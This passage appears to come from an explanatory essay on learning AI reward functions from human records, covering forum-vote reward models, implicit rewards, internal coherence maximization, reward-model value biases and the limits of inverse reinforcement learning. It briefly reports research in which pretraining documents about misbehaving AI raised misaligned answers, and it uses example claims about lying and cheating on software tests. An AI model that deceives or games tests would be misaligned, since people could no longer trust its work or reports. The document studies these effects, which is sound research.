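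In each case the researchers' own values partly determined what the system learned. They chose a comic with clear lessons, discarded what they found offensive and left theft out of the pharmacy scenario. This is a reasonable way to build a reward and takes much less work than judging every action, but it falls well short of learning values from stories that nobody has selected or edited. Riedl and Harrison told TNW (2016), a technology news site, that their method suited robots with a narrow range of tasks and that even an agent with the right values might not avoid all harm.

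### What language models have taken over

Riedl told WABE that his group used simple stories because AI could not yet truly understand novels and films. Language models now do several tasks that the early systems did with crowd workers, word comparisons or hand-drawn graphs. Peng and colleagues had ChatGPT write some of their example stories. Its story about buying clothes mentioned a directory of shops that didn't exist in the game, but the agent still completed the task. In *Story Morals*, Hobson, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 and similar models to extract the lessons that stories convey, a task with no equivalent in the plot graph.

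Harrison (2024) returned to comics in slides for an ethics workshop, where he lists their black-and-white morality as a problem. The slides include what appears to be a prompt for a language model to classify a person's action according to human values or norms. The prompt describes the scene as well as the action, so the model has some of the context that Frazier and colleagues' classifier lacked. But the classification now depends on what the language model learned in its own training, rather than on labels from Goofus and Gallant.

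## Language-model pretraining as a source of reward

A language model that classifies people's conduct, as in Harrison's slides, relies on what it learned from its training text. During pretraining it processes an enormous amount of text, most of it by human writers, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the model π to make this sum as high as possible:

the sum over every position of ln π(next token | text so far)

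Nobody marks the text as good or bad, but much of it is hard to predict without some grasp of what people approve of. Suppose a woman writes on an advice forum that she has read her flatmate's diary, and the first reply begins "That was". If the next word is "wrong", a model that gives it a probability of 0.3 adds −1.2 to the sum, while a model that gives it 0.01 adds −4.6. Reviews, apologies and court judgments contain similar examples, so training pushes the model to predict praise and blame as well as correct spelling.

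The result is a model of many people's judgements, not a single standard. After a boast on a forum for burglars, the best prediction may be admiration. Anybody who wants a reward from a base model therefore has to pick out the judgements they care about. Researchers do this by training the model further on people's choices, by calculating with its probabilities, or by asking it for a verdict. (Whether an agent that can predict these judgements will also act on them is a separate question.)

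### Human choices on top of a language model

A reward model for text takes a prompt and an answer and gives the pair a number r. Developers usually train it on comparisons in which somebody preferred answer A to answer B, and make this probability as high as possible:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

This is noisy rationality with two options, like the ranking formula in Rank2Reward. But the network has to understand both answers to compare them, and it can't learn a language from a few thousand comparisons. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) gives this as the reason developers usually make a reward model by fine-tuning a large language model. They typically replace its last layer, which produces a probability for every token, with one that produces a single number.

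In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI started from GPT-2 and paid people to pick the best of four continuations of a text. About 5,000 choices were enough to make the model's stories more cheerful or more descriptive. For summaries they collected 60,000 choices, and the resulting models mostly copied sentences from the article.

The web contains many comparisons that nobody has to pay for. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used them for an extra training stage between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning on human feedback. They took votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the forum site Reddit, and vandalism on Wikipedia that editors had quickly reverted. These votes and reversions are naturally occurring labels, since people made them to sort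 answers and repair articles.

The team then fine-tuned the models on small sets of comparisons and measured their accuracy on seven tests, which covered summaries, common sense and ethics. With 500 or 5,000 comparisons, the extra stage raised the large models' average accuracy. In separate experiments, Askell and colleagues found that learning from preferences worked much better than plain imitation when answers ranged from poor to excellent, but made little difference when answers were either right or wrong. They reason that a model also learns from comparisons what not to do.

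### Fifteen million votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, studied the effect of using such votes as the main training material. For each forum question, they picked two answers at random and treated the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as preferred. They first trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. The table shows how often it chose the right answer on other people's tests, where guessing would give 50%. ArmoRM is an existing open-source reward model.

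| Source of the votes | Human preferences between chatbot answers | Questions with a correct answer | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% | 60.7% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics board only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| None (ArmoRM) | 60.2% | 64.3% | 89.8% | 75.4% |

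Votes on mathematics answers predicted people's preferences between chatbots just as well as votes from all of Stack Exchange did. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that general human preferences transfer between subjects. What transfers may be narrower, such as a preference for answers that are correct and to the point. Reddit votes predicted human preferences worst, which fits the suspicion that people often upvote jokes.

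The team then collected about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. More votes made every model better at spotting answers that were well written but wrong or off topic. On questions with a correct answer, only the largest model improved consistently, and the smallest didn't improve on any of the tests. On tests of subjective preference, more votes didn't help any of the models.

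Length explains part of this. Early in training, the model picked the right answer 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer one, but only 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. The first figure then held steady while the second rose, so the model gradually stopped using length as a shortcut. But casual human raters and GPT-4, which supplied the labels for two of the subjective tests, often favour longer and more heavily formatted answers, so a model that has stopped favouring them scores lower. When the researchers corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter model mostly beat the smaller ones, but more votes still brought no improvement. They suspect that the preferences of forum users and the test's raters also conflict in other ways.

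Training on votes helps most when direct feedback is scarce. The table shows the largest model's accuracy after fine-tuning on a small and a large set of labelled comparisons, with and without prior training on votes.

| Test | 7,000 comparisons | Votes, then 7,000 | 800,000 comparisons | Votes, then 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences between chatbot answers | 64.8% | 66.7% | 68.1% | 68.9% |
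| Computer code | 60.8% | 69.3% | 72.2% | 73.5% |
| Mathematics | 72.8% | 77.7% | 87.8% | 86.2% |
| Polished but wrong answers | 83.1% | 89.8% | 87.9% | 87.5% |

Leike and colleagues hoped that existing data would reduce how much feedback a reward model needs, and these results support that hope. For code, using votes plus 7,000 comparisons came within three points of using 800,000 comparisons alone. For human preferences, the votes closed a little over half the gap, but even the best reward model disagreed with people nearly a third of the time. Some of that disagreement is probably unavoidable, because two people who compare the same chatbot answers often disagree with each other.

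Other researchers have tried to begin training without preference labels. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, train a reward model on a large amount of unlabelled data before fine-tuning it on labelled preferences. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, pretrain a model to measure how different two policies are, so that it can later reward a policy for getting closer to a desired one.

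### A reward from two sets of probabilities

A reward can also come directly from the probabilities that language models give to text. Suppose a developer starts with a model π₁ and uses reinforcement learning to produce a model π₂. The usual objective rewards good answers but charges the model for drifting away from π₁:

(average reward of π₂'s answers) − β × KL(π₂ ‖ π₁)

KL is the same measure of mismatch as in VIPER's objective, here the average of ln(π₂/π₁) over π₂'s answers. The number β sets the price of drifting. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best possible π₂ is

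π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this π₂, the quantity r − β ln(π₂/π₁) is the same for every answer, so the model would gain nothing by moving a little probability from one answer to another. Solving the formula for r gives

r(x, y) = β × ln(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + β × ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when comparing answers. The rest is the *implicit reward*, the reward that would explain why the two models give the same text different probabilities.

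Suppose somebody asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. The original model gives "boil some vinegar in it" a probability of 0.02, and the trained model gives it 0.08. With β = 1, the implicit reward is ln(0.08 / 0.02) = ln 4, or about 1.39. "Buy a new kettle" falls from 0.20 to 0.10, so its implicit reward is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The vinegar answer's reward is 2.08 higher, although the trained model still gives the new kettle a slightly higher probability. The formula for comparisons turns this difference into a probability of 0.89 that the feedback favoured vinegar.

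*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced a training method based on this formula. The method adjusts π₂ until the implicit reward agrees with people's comparisons. It doesn't need a separate reward model, but it still needs the comparisons. In principle, well-chosen unlabelled text could replace them. If π₂ is a copy of π₁ trained further on, say, respected repair manuals, the log-ratio rewards answers that resemble those manuals. But the person who chose the manuals has done part of the judging, and the reward also favours their writers' phrasing.

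### A reward from one model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that a single language model is enough. They treat writing as a series of choices, where the text so far is the situation s and the next token is the action a. If writers choose tokens by noisy rationality, then

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / α) / the sum of exp(Q(s, a′) / α) over every token a′

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect after choosing a, and a low α means that writers choose reliably. A language model computes its probabilities with the same kind of formula, using a score for each token called a *logit*. Training it to predict the next token therefore solves the same problem as fitting Q to the writers' choices, which makes it a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The trained model's logits can then serve as Q.

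The reward for one token is the value of choosing it minus the value V(s′) of the situation it leads to:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = α × ln π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

When the rewards for a whole answer are added up, each V after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and they cancel:

reward for the answer = α × ln π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt)

This agrees with the implicit reward in the special case where π₁ gives every sequence of tokens the same probability. In the kettle example, if the trained model is the only one available and α = 1, vinegar scores ln 0.08 = −2.53 and the new kettle scores ln 0.10 = −2.30 (leaving out V, which is the same for both). The new kettle now scores higher because the formula gives the most reward to whatever the model would most probably write.

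Li and colleagues accept that answers which occur often in the training text get a higher reward. This is reasonable if the writers were good at what they did, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal expert demonstrations among the proof's assumptions. But web text contains popular misconceptions as well as expert answers, and the formula treats both as evidence of what writers were trying to achieve.

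The theory also gives a tighter error bound for reinforcement learning with the model's own reward than for imitation alone. Let ε be the largest error in the language model's log-probabilities for a token, and H the length of an answer. The language model's shortfall from the experts' performance grows at most in proportion to H²ε, because an early mistake leads to unfamiliar text and more mistakes. After reinforcement learning, the shortfall grows at most in proportion to Hε. These are upper bounds, so they don't predict the actual shortfall. A second round would bring no further gain, because the new model is already the best one for that reward, and a reward extracted from it would lead back to the same model.

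Li and colleagues' main test was RM-Bench, which measures how often a reward picks the better of two answers. Their reward was right 70.2% of the time, against 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained on preferences. It did much better than that model on general conversation (84.7% against 69.5%) but worse on mathematics, code and safety. Asking the language model the reward came from whether an answer was good reached only 64.6%. That language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already been trained further to follow instructions, so the result doesn't show that the reward was present after pretraining alone.

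The calculation also departs from the theory by giving later tokens less weight, so the reward depended mostly on how an answer began. On this test, Li and colleagues multiplied the weight of each successive token by 0.93 until it reached a floor of 0.03, after about 50 tokens. For the other tests they used 0.95 and no floor, so the hundredth token counted for less than 1% as much as the first.

The reward changes with the instructions in the prompt. Li and colleagues used other researchers' instructions for academic, business, literary and entertainment answers. Each version of the reward was most accurate on its own subject, at 63% to 77%. The version for literature and art agreed with the academic preferences only 32% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. So the model can supply many different rewards, and the user picks one by describing what a good answer should be like.

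Li and colleagues also trained a mathematics model with its own reward, and its average score on five tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The model belongs to the Qwen family. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) warn in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that Qwen models can improve on such benchmarks even when the rewards are random, which they blame on test material that leaked into the pretraining text. Training the same model with random rewards would have shown how much of the gain came from the reward itself.

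Another weakness of rewards from probabilities is that they depend on wording. "Boil some vinegar in it" and "heat up a little vinegar inside" give the same advice but have different probabilities. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how training changes implicit and explicit reward models. It concludes that implicit ones often generalise worse because they rely on superficial cues from individual tokens, whereas explicit ones use the network's internal representation of the whole answer. *AgentRM* (2025) compared explicit rewards, implicit rewards and a language model's verdicts for agents doing long tasks, and explicit rewards worked best.

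Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own reward could amplify its biases, because it would earn reward for false or harmful answers that fit the patterns it has learned. They suggest occasional corrections from people or fixed rules.

### Asking the model to judge

A developer can show a model an answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward, much as TOPReward uses the probability of "True". Li and colleagues point out that this is their formula applied to a one-token answer, here "Yes". Asking about correctness makes a large practical difference, because the model then evaluates a text by its meaning, and an unusual answer can score well.

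In *Motif* (2023), Martin Klissarov, Pierluca D'Oro and colleagues trained an agent to play the dungeon game NetHack using judgments from the language model Llama 2. NetHack describes events in short messages, such as the discovery of a hidden passage. They showed Llama 2 pairs of these messages and asked which was the better sign of progress. They trained a reward model on its choices, and the agent learned from that reward model, so Llama 2 didn't have to run during play. An agent that received only this reward reached a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself.

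The story-based rewards needed a collection of stories about each errand, but Motif relied on whatever Llama 2 had learned about adventures and games in general. It still depends on captions, so it can't reward anything they leave out. It also relied on human help, because Llama 2's chat version made the choices. According to Wen and colleagues, developers trained that version on nearly 30,000 demonstrations and three million human preferences after pretraining.

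### Labels that fit together

Wen and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to do without those human labels. Asking a base model directly doesn't work well. Llama base models were right between 48% and 60% of the time on three tests with two possible answers to each question. But base models are good at continuing patterns, so a model that sees many correctly labelled examples can often label the next one correctly. The researchers therefore looked for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from all the others.

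Their method, *internal coherence maximization*, gives a set of labels this score:

score = α × (the sum over all examples of ln P(its label | all the other examples and labels)) − number of contradictions

The first term is high if the labels seem to follow a single idea. The second blocks a trivial solution, since labelling everything "true" is also easy to predict. For example, the claims might be that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. At most one claim in each pair can be true. A model given the label "true" for the claim that honesty is more harmless will probably predict "true" for the claim that correct code is more harmless, so these labels support each other. Flipping all four labels would cause no contradiction, but the model assigns the flipped labels a lower probability because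 of what "harmless" usually means.

There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all. The algorithm starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, repairs any contradictions, and recalculates the score. It keeps any change that raises the score. If the score falls by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks. A change that lowers the score by 5 is kept 61% of the time when T is 10, but less than 1% of the time when T is 1. This lets the algorithm recover from a bad start early on and settle on a set of labels later. It can also return to earlier examples and relabel them, and it needs two to four rounds per example on average.

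The table shows the accuracy of Llama models fine-tuned on labels from different sources. In the first two rows, the models judge whether a solution or a claim is correct. In the third, they judge which of two answers is more helpful and harmless, and in the last, which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Test | Benchmark or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
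| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.1% (correct labels) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% (correct labels) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Helpful and harmless answers (Alpaca) | 65.5% (one person's choice per pair) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Sex of a blog's author | 80.5% (correct labels) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

Human annotators guessed the blogger's sex correctly only 60% of the time, so a base model's labels can be more accurate than people's. The Alpaca result is the most relevant to rewards, because the correct answer is the majority choice of four people. A model trained without the human labels agreed with the majority slightly more often than a model trained on individual people's choices, though both accuracies were modest. This is plausible if individual choices contain many mistakes and personal quirks, and the base model's labels are closer to a common view.

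Wen and colleagues write that their results at first looked too good to be true. They reran the algorithm on a file without the correct labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model. They also compared the algorithm's labels with correct labels to which they had added random mistakes, making both sets equally accurate. The algorithm's labels worked better as examples in a model's prompt. The researchers suspect that even the algorithm's errors fit the model's understanding of the task, which makes the labels easier to learn from.

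Wen and colleagues then trained an assistant. Using a version of the method for longer texts, they had a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of answers according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's own human labels. The two did equally well on average, though the first scored higher on conversation and safety, and the second on mathematics and code. However, the scores came from another Anthropic reward model, and the researchers report no human ratings of the two assistants.

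The method did less well when the reward models were tested directly. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, training on 5,000 of the method's labels worked slightly better than training on 5,000 human labels. With Claude 4 Sonnet it worked less well, largely because of two difficult sets of questions about conversation and mathematics. On these, most of the reward models did little better than chance, but the Sonnet model trained on human labels was right 66% of the time. With either model, the method still beat training on only 512 human labels, and producing more of its labels takes only computing time.

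Wen and colleagues showed the method's clearest limit with a test they designed it to fail. They imagined a reader who likes poems about the sun, and counted a poem as better if it contained the word "sun". The model had to judge which of two poems was better without being told about this taste, and it did no better than chance. The method can bring out ideas that are prominent in the pretraining text, but people have to supply their own particular preferences. Wen and colleagues also say that people would still have to write down the principles an assistant should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended.

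*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes an explanation for why such methods work. It treats coherence as a preference for labels with a short description, where the pretrained model determines what counts as short. It also notes that the process is only partly unsupervised once pretraining is included. The labels reflect text that people wrote for other purposes.

### Values that come with the model

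Pretraining may give a reward model preferences that nobody chose, as well as its understanding of language. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such preferences in ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma.

The researchers used 54 wordings of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half asking about the best thing and half about the worst. Each reward model scored 263 words as possible answers. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure *agency*, which concerns individual goals ("success", "capability"), and *communion*, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends"). The researchers then compared how highly the models ranked the two groups of words.

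When the question was what is best, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was what is worst. This rules out the simplest explanation, that each family gives high scores to certain words whatever the question. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which Christian and colleagues call medium. For two bell curves that far apart, a random draw from the higher one exceeds a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time.

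The difference is easier to see at the top of the rankings. Among all the tokens that both families share, the ten highest-scoring answers for Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models. One developer had trained reward models from both families on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

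Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the probabilities of the language models themselves, both before and after training to follow instructions. They also calculated the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The plain log-ratio is misleading here, because a nonsense token that rises from one in a billion to one in a million gets a reward of 6.9, far above the vinegar's 1.39. They therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

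weighted score = ½ (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

The vinegar's score is then 0.05 × 1.39, or 0.07, and the nonsense token's is nearly 0. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, such as "obedience", and it recovered all ten. When they compared a small Llama with a small Gemma, "Freedom" had the highest score of all 85,517 tokens and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

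Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a Llama model and a Gemma model, each with two to three billion parameters, to find out whether preference data could remove the difference. They kept everything else about the training identical.

| Preference data | Comparisons | Difference between families at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama and Gemma | about 77,000 | Narrowed early in training, then stayed |
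| Unified Feedback, Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 106,000 | Smaller with more data; it took about 100,000 to offset it |
| Unified Feedback, Qwen against Llama or Gemma | up to 106,000 | Did not close |
| Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models | over 630,000 | Still large |

The work in the last row used a training method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write, which may have preserved its biases too. All the training experiments in the first three rows used small models, and the questions called for one-word answers. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in longer answers. None of these experiments used anything like the 15 million votes in *WorldPM*. Training on that many might reduce the difference further or replace it with the tastes of Stack Exchange users.

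There is no correct answer to whether love or freedom is the greatest thing, and a benchmark of helpful answers would hardly detect which one a model favours. But a developer who chooses Llama because it is fast or free also gets its leanings. If the assistant and the reward model both start from Llama, the reward favours those leanings, and the penalty for drifting from the original model helps preserve them in the assistant.

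Llama and Gemma differ in training text and design, among other things, so comparing them can't show which texts are responsible. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) varied the text directly, though they measured the behaviour of language models, not reward models. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text with different amounts of discussion of AI systems. Adding documents about misbehaving AI systems made the models behave worse in tests, while adding documents about well-behaved ones reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them.

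A language model can learn how a computer is likely to act from a novel in which a computer turns on its crew, even though the novelist was writing for people. The documents that improved behaviour were synthetic and made for the experiment. A developer who adds such documents is choosing what to teach, as Frazier and colleagues did when they chose a comic with a well-behaved boy in it.

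## Why the record does not settle what people want

An archive of video and prose can show what people want on its own only if the data single out one reward function. This property is called *identifiability*, and the following argument concludes that the data lack it, however plentiful they are.

1. The archive contains what people did and wrote, but not the rewards that led them to do it.
2. What people do depends on what they want and also on how they turn wants into actions, mistakes included.
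3. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person turns wants into actions.
4. Choosing the simplest combination that fits does not reliably give the right one.

### If people chose perfectly

Even a person who never makes mistakes leaves the reward open. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions are compatible with a perfectly rational person's behaviour. Write R for the list of rewards in each situation, P_π for the table of probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the observed policy, and P_a for the same table if the person always took action a. The policy is the best possible one exactly when, for every action a,

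(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each situation under the observed policy. The condition therefore requires each observed action to lead, on average, to a situation at least as valuable as any other action would. A reward of 0 everywhere always meets it. Ng and Russell suggest, as a heuristic, choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives most clearly.

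Some of the ambiguity is harmless. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, much as a price is the same in dollars and cents. The ambiguity that matters is between different wants. A woman who goes to the kitchen every morning may want coffee, or she may like the view from the window. If somebody moved the coffee machine into the hall, her route would show which. Amin and Singh prove that a learner that can rearrange the environment freely needs only a small number of such experiments to identify the reward, apart from the harmless differences. (A person who wants nothing remains an exception, since they might do anything.)

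A researcher cannot move the coffee machine in an old film to see whether the person would act differently. The archive contains many kitchens with the machine in other places, but different people live in them, so a difference in behaviour could come from the person or from the machine's position.

### Inferring the planner too

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that people choose well. They use *planner* to mean whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy, including all the person's biases. A planner p and a reward function R explain a policy π if p(R) = π. A planner that ignores its input and always produces π meets this condition for every R, so the person's behaviour cannot rule out any reward function. This holds even though they give the learner complete knowledge of the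 policy and of how the world works, so it could already predict everything the person does and more footage would add nothing.

The table applies their argument to the tea drinker who walks past the coffee. The top three rows are what they call *degenerate* pairs.

| How the person turns wants into actions | What the person wants | What a robot that served this want would do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same thing whatever the rewards are | Nothing; every reward is 0 | Anything |
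| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for exactly what they do, 0 for anything else | Keep them doing exactly what they do, mistakes included |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for exactly what they do, 0 for anything else | Stop them from doing it |
| Plans sensibly, with some lapses | Tea | Fetch tea |
| Plans equally well, but for the worst outcome | The reverse of the row above | Keep tea away from them |

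When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying the planner to the reward is a short step that produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than a description of the policy. The degenerate pairs add only a few short instructions to the policy, so they are close to that minimum. The reversed pair in the last row differs from the sensible one by two minus signs, so it is about as simple.

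The sensible pair is probably longer than the degenerate ones, though Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture. It has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for goods. A complete account of human planning would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. All the results also depend on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the true pair has the shortest description.

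In practice the reversed pair is the more serious difficulty, because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible account were the simplest, its mirror image would be nearly as simple in any language that can express a minus sign briefly. This would hardly matter in physics, because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, someone who only wants predictions can use either of two theories that always predict the same thing. But a robot deciding whether to fetch someone tea has to choose between the two accounts, because they disagree about whether the person wants it.

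### The tea drinker again

Changing the sign of one number, β, in the noisy-rationality formula gives the same reversal. With β = 1, the walk to the tea gave a probability of 0.94 that the person wanted tea. With β = −1, the formula describes a person who chooses worse options more often than better ones.

| If the person wants | Chance of walking to the tea, β = 1 | The same, β = −1 |
|---|---|---|
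| Tea | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Coffee | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The probability that they want tea is now 0.269 / (0.269 + 0.953), or 0.22. After five mornings of the same walk, it falls to 0.002, so more footage makes the learner more certain of the opposite conclusion.

An observer who considers β = 1 and β = −1 equally likely learns nothing from one walk about which drink the person prefers, because the two numbers in each row average 0.5. Five walks make matters worse by lowering the probability of tea to 0.21, because a perverse coffee lover makes the walk 95% of the time and a sensible tea lover only 73%.

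Almost anybody would rightly dismiss β = −1 at once, because they already assume that people mostly try to get what they want. The clip itself gives no reason to dismiss it.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of the general point. Suppose two worlds would produce exactly the same archive but call for different actions. A program that sees only the archive behaves the same way in both, so its chances of choosing correctly in the two worlds add up to at most 1. It is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of them, however long the archive is. The proof doesn't rule out learning what people want, because a program can use reliable statements of preference, deliberate experiments or justified assumptions to tell the two worlds apart.

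### Wrong models of people

The usual problem in learning what people want from their behaviour is a model of human choice that is roughly right but wrong in some detail. In a 2017 post on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe YouTube videos, history books and literature as a rich source of data on human behaviour, but argue that the techniques of the time would struggle to use it. Several of their examples concern things a recording leaves out.

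Video and prose may not show what a person knew or believed, which makes it hard to infer what they wanted. Suppose someone walks to a café, finds it closed and goes home. A learner that assumes she knew it was closed will conclude that she wanted a walk. Text can mislead in the same way. A diarist who takes a useless remedy may believe in it, may have picked up the wrong bottle, or may like the side effects, and each explanation implies a different want.

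A learner can mistake necessity for preference when it doesn't know what options a person had. If a cook in a 1950s film washes every plate by hand, a learner that wrongly assumes she has a dishwasher will conclude that she enjoys washing up. People can also disagree about what counts as a choice. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, a pilot in a film hits back at an attacker by reflex. A program that labels the frame as a deliberate action has already assumed that the punch is evidence of his values.

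A person may do a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that represents her as enjoying boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time, but it would also predict that she would ignore a shortcut to the goal. A model that includes her goal but misrepresents how the work leads to it may predict her behaviour less accurately. Video makes such goals harder to infer because it mostly consists of short clips of different people, so a learner rarely sees the same person on day 1 and day 100.

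Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to expect that a model with the right goal will better predict details, such as which chapters a student rereads before an exam. But they point out that language models built on grammatical theory had predicted text less well than simpler models that ignored it.

**Weakness of will.** Steinhardt and Evans simulated what two learners would infer about Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. The first learner assumed rational choice with random noise. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to finishing the paper mattering less to her than avoiding the work. When she finished the paper, its estimate returned roughly to its starting point, because it now attributed all her behaviour to noise. The second learner allowed that she might give too much weight to the present, and it never assigned a high probability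 to her not caring about the paper.

Alice finishes her paper, but Bob, a long-term smoker in another example, would carry on smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well across many hypothetical situations, so extra data would not refute it. Friends who think he is addicted rely on experience of addiction and a view of what is good for him.

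In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that there is no guarantee that a slightly wrong model will lead to only a slightly wrong reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the person's discount rate γ or about how actions change the world, the standard models can't guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward and the person's true one is below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate call very large.

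For example, suppose a finished cup of coffee is worth 1 to a woman whose discount factor γ is 0.9, and the learner assumes 0.91. The learner could also infer a reward of 910 for filling the kettle and −1,000 at the next step. Under the assumed γ these cancel, since 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0, so they don't change the behaviour it predicts and her actual behaviour can't rule them out. With the correct γ they leave 910 − 900 = 10. A robot that planned with these rewards and the correct γ could then get ten times as much from filling the kettle as from finishing the coffee.

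This is a worst case, and a learner that prefers small rewards would discard the 910. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, provided the true one is still among them. They also note that a wrong β does not cause this problem. Someone who knows the exact probability of every choice can work out the differences in value up to the factor β, so a wrong positive β only changes their scale. β mattered in the tea example because the observer saw only one walk. More footage of the same person would help with that, but it wouldn't fix a wrong γ.

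### What people record and publish

The archive is not a fair sample of behaviour, although the argument so far has assumed that it is. It over-represents successes, and it records people who behave differently because they have an audience. A man with a cooking channel, for example, arranges the food on his plate more carefully when the camera is on.

Suppose half the people in a town drink instant coffee and half make elaborate cappuccinos, and the cappuccino makers upload nine times as many clips. Then 90% of the town's coffee videos show cappuccinos. A learner that watches more of these clips will estimate the 90% more precisely, but it won't learn that only half the people make cappuccinos. To correct the estimate, somebody has to find out how often each group uploads, which the clips don't show.

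Publishers select for what people will pay to read. Sales of murder mysteries are good evidence that readers enjoy the genre, but not that they want real murders to happen. Steinhardt and Evans also point out that many people have limited ability to use a computer, so online records reveal little about their values. Even people who are online all day leave incomplete records, which may show a student reading course notes but not the exam and job that followed.

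*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak, 2023) compared language models' answers to US public opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the divide between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it persisted when the researchers steered the models towards a particular group. The groups whose opinions the models reflected poorly included people over 65 and widowed people.

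These were the models of 2023, and some had already been trained on human feedback, so the mismatch can't be attributed to pretraining text alone. The broader problem has persisted, since the reward models that Christian and colleagues examined in 2026 still had value biases inherited from pretraining. Santurkar and colleagues could detect the mismatch only because pollsters had asked a representative sample of people what they thought, and they could not have found it using an archive of what people chose to write.

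### Stating the assumptions

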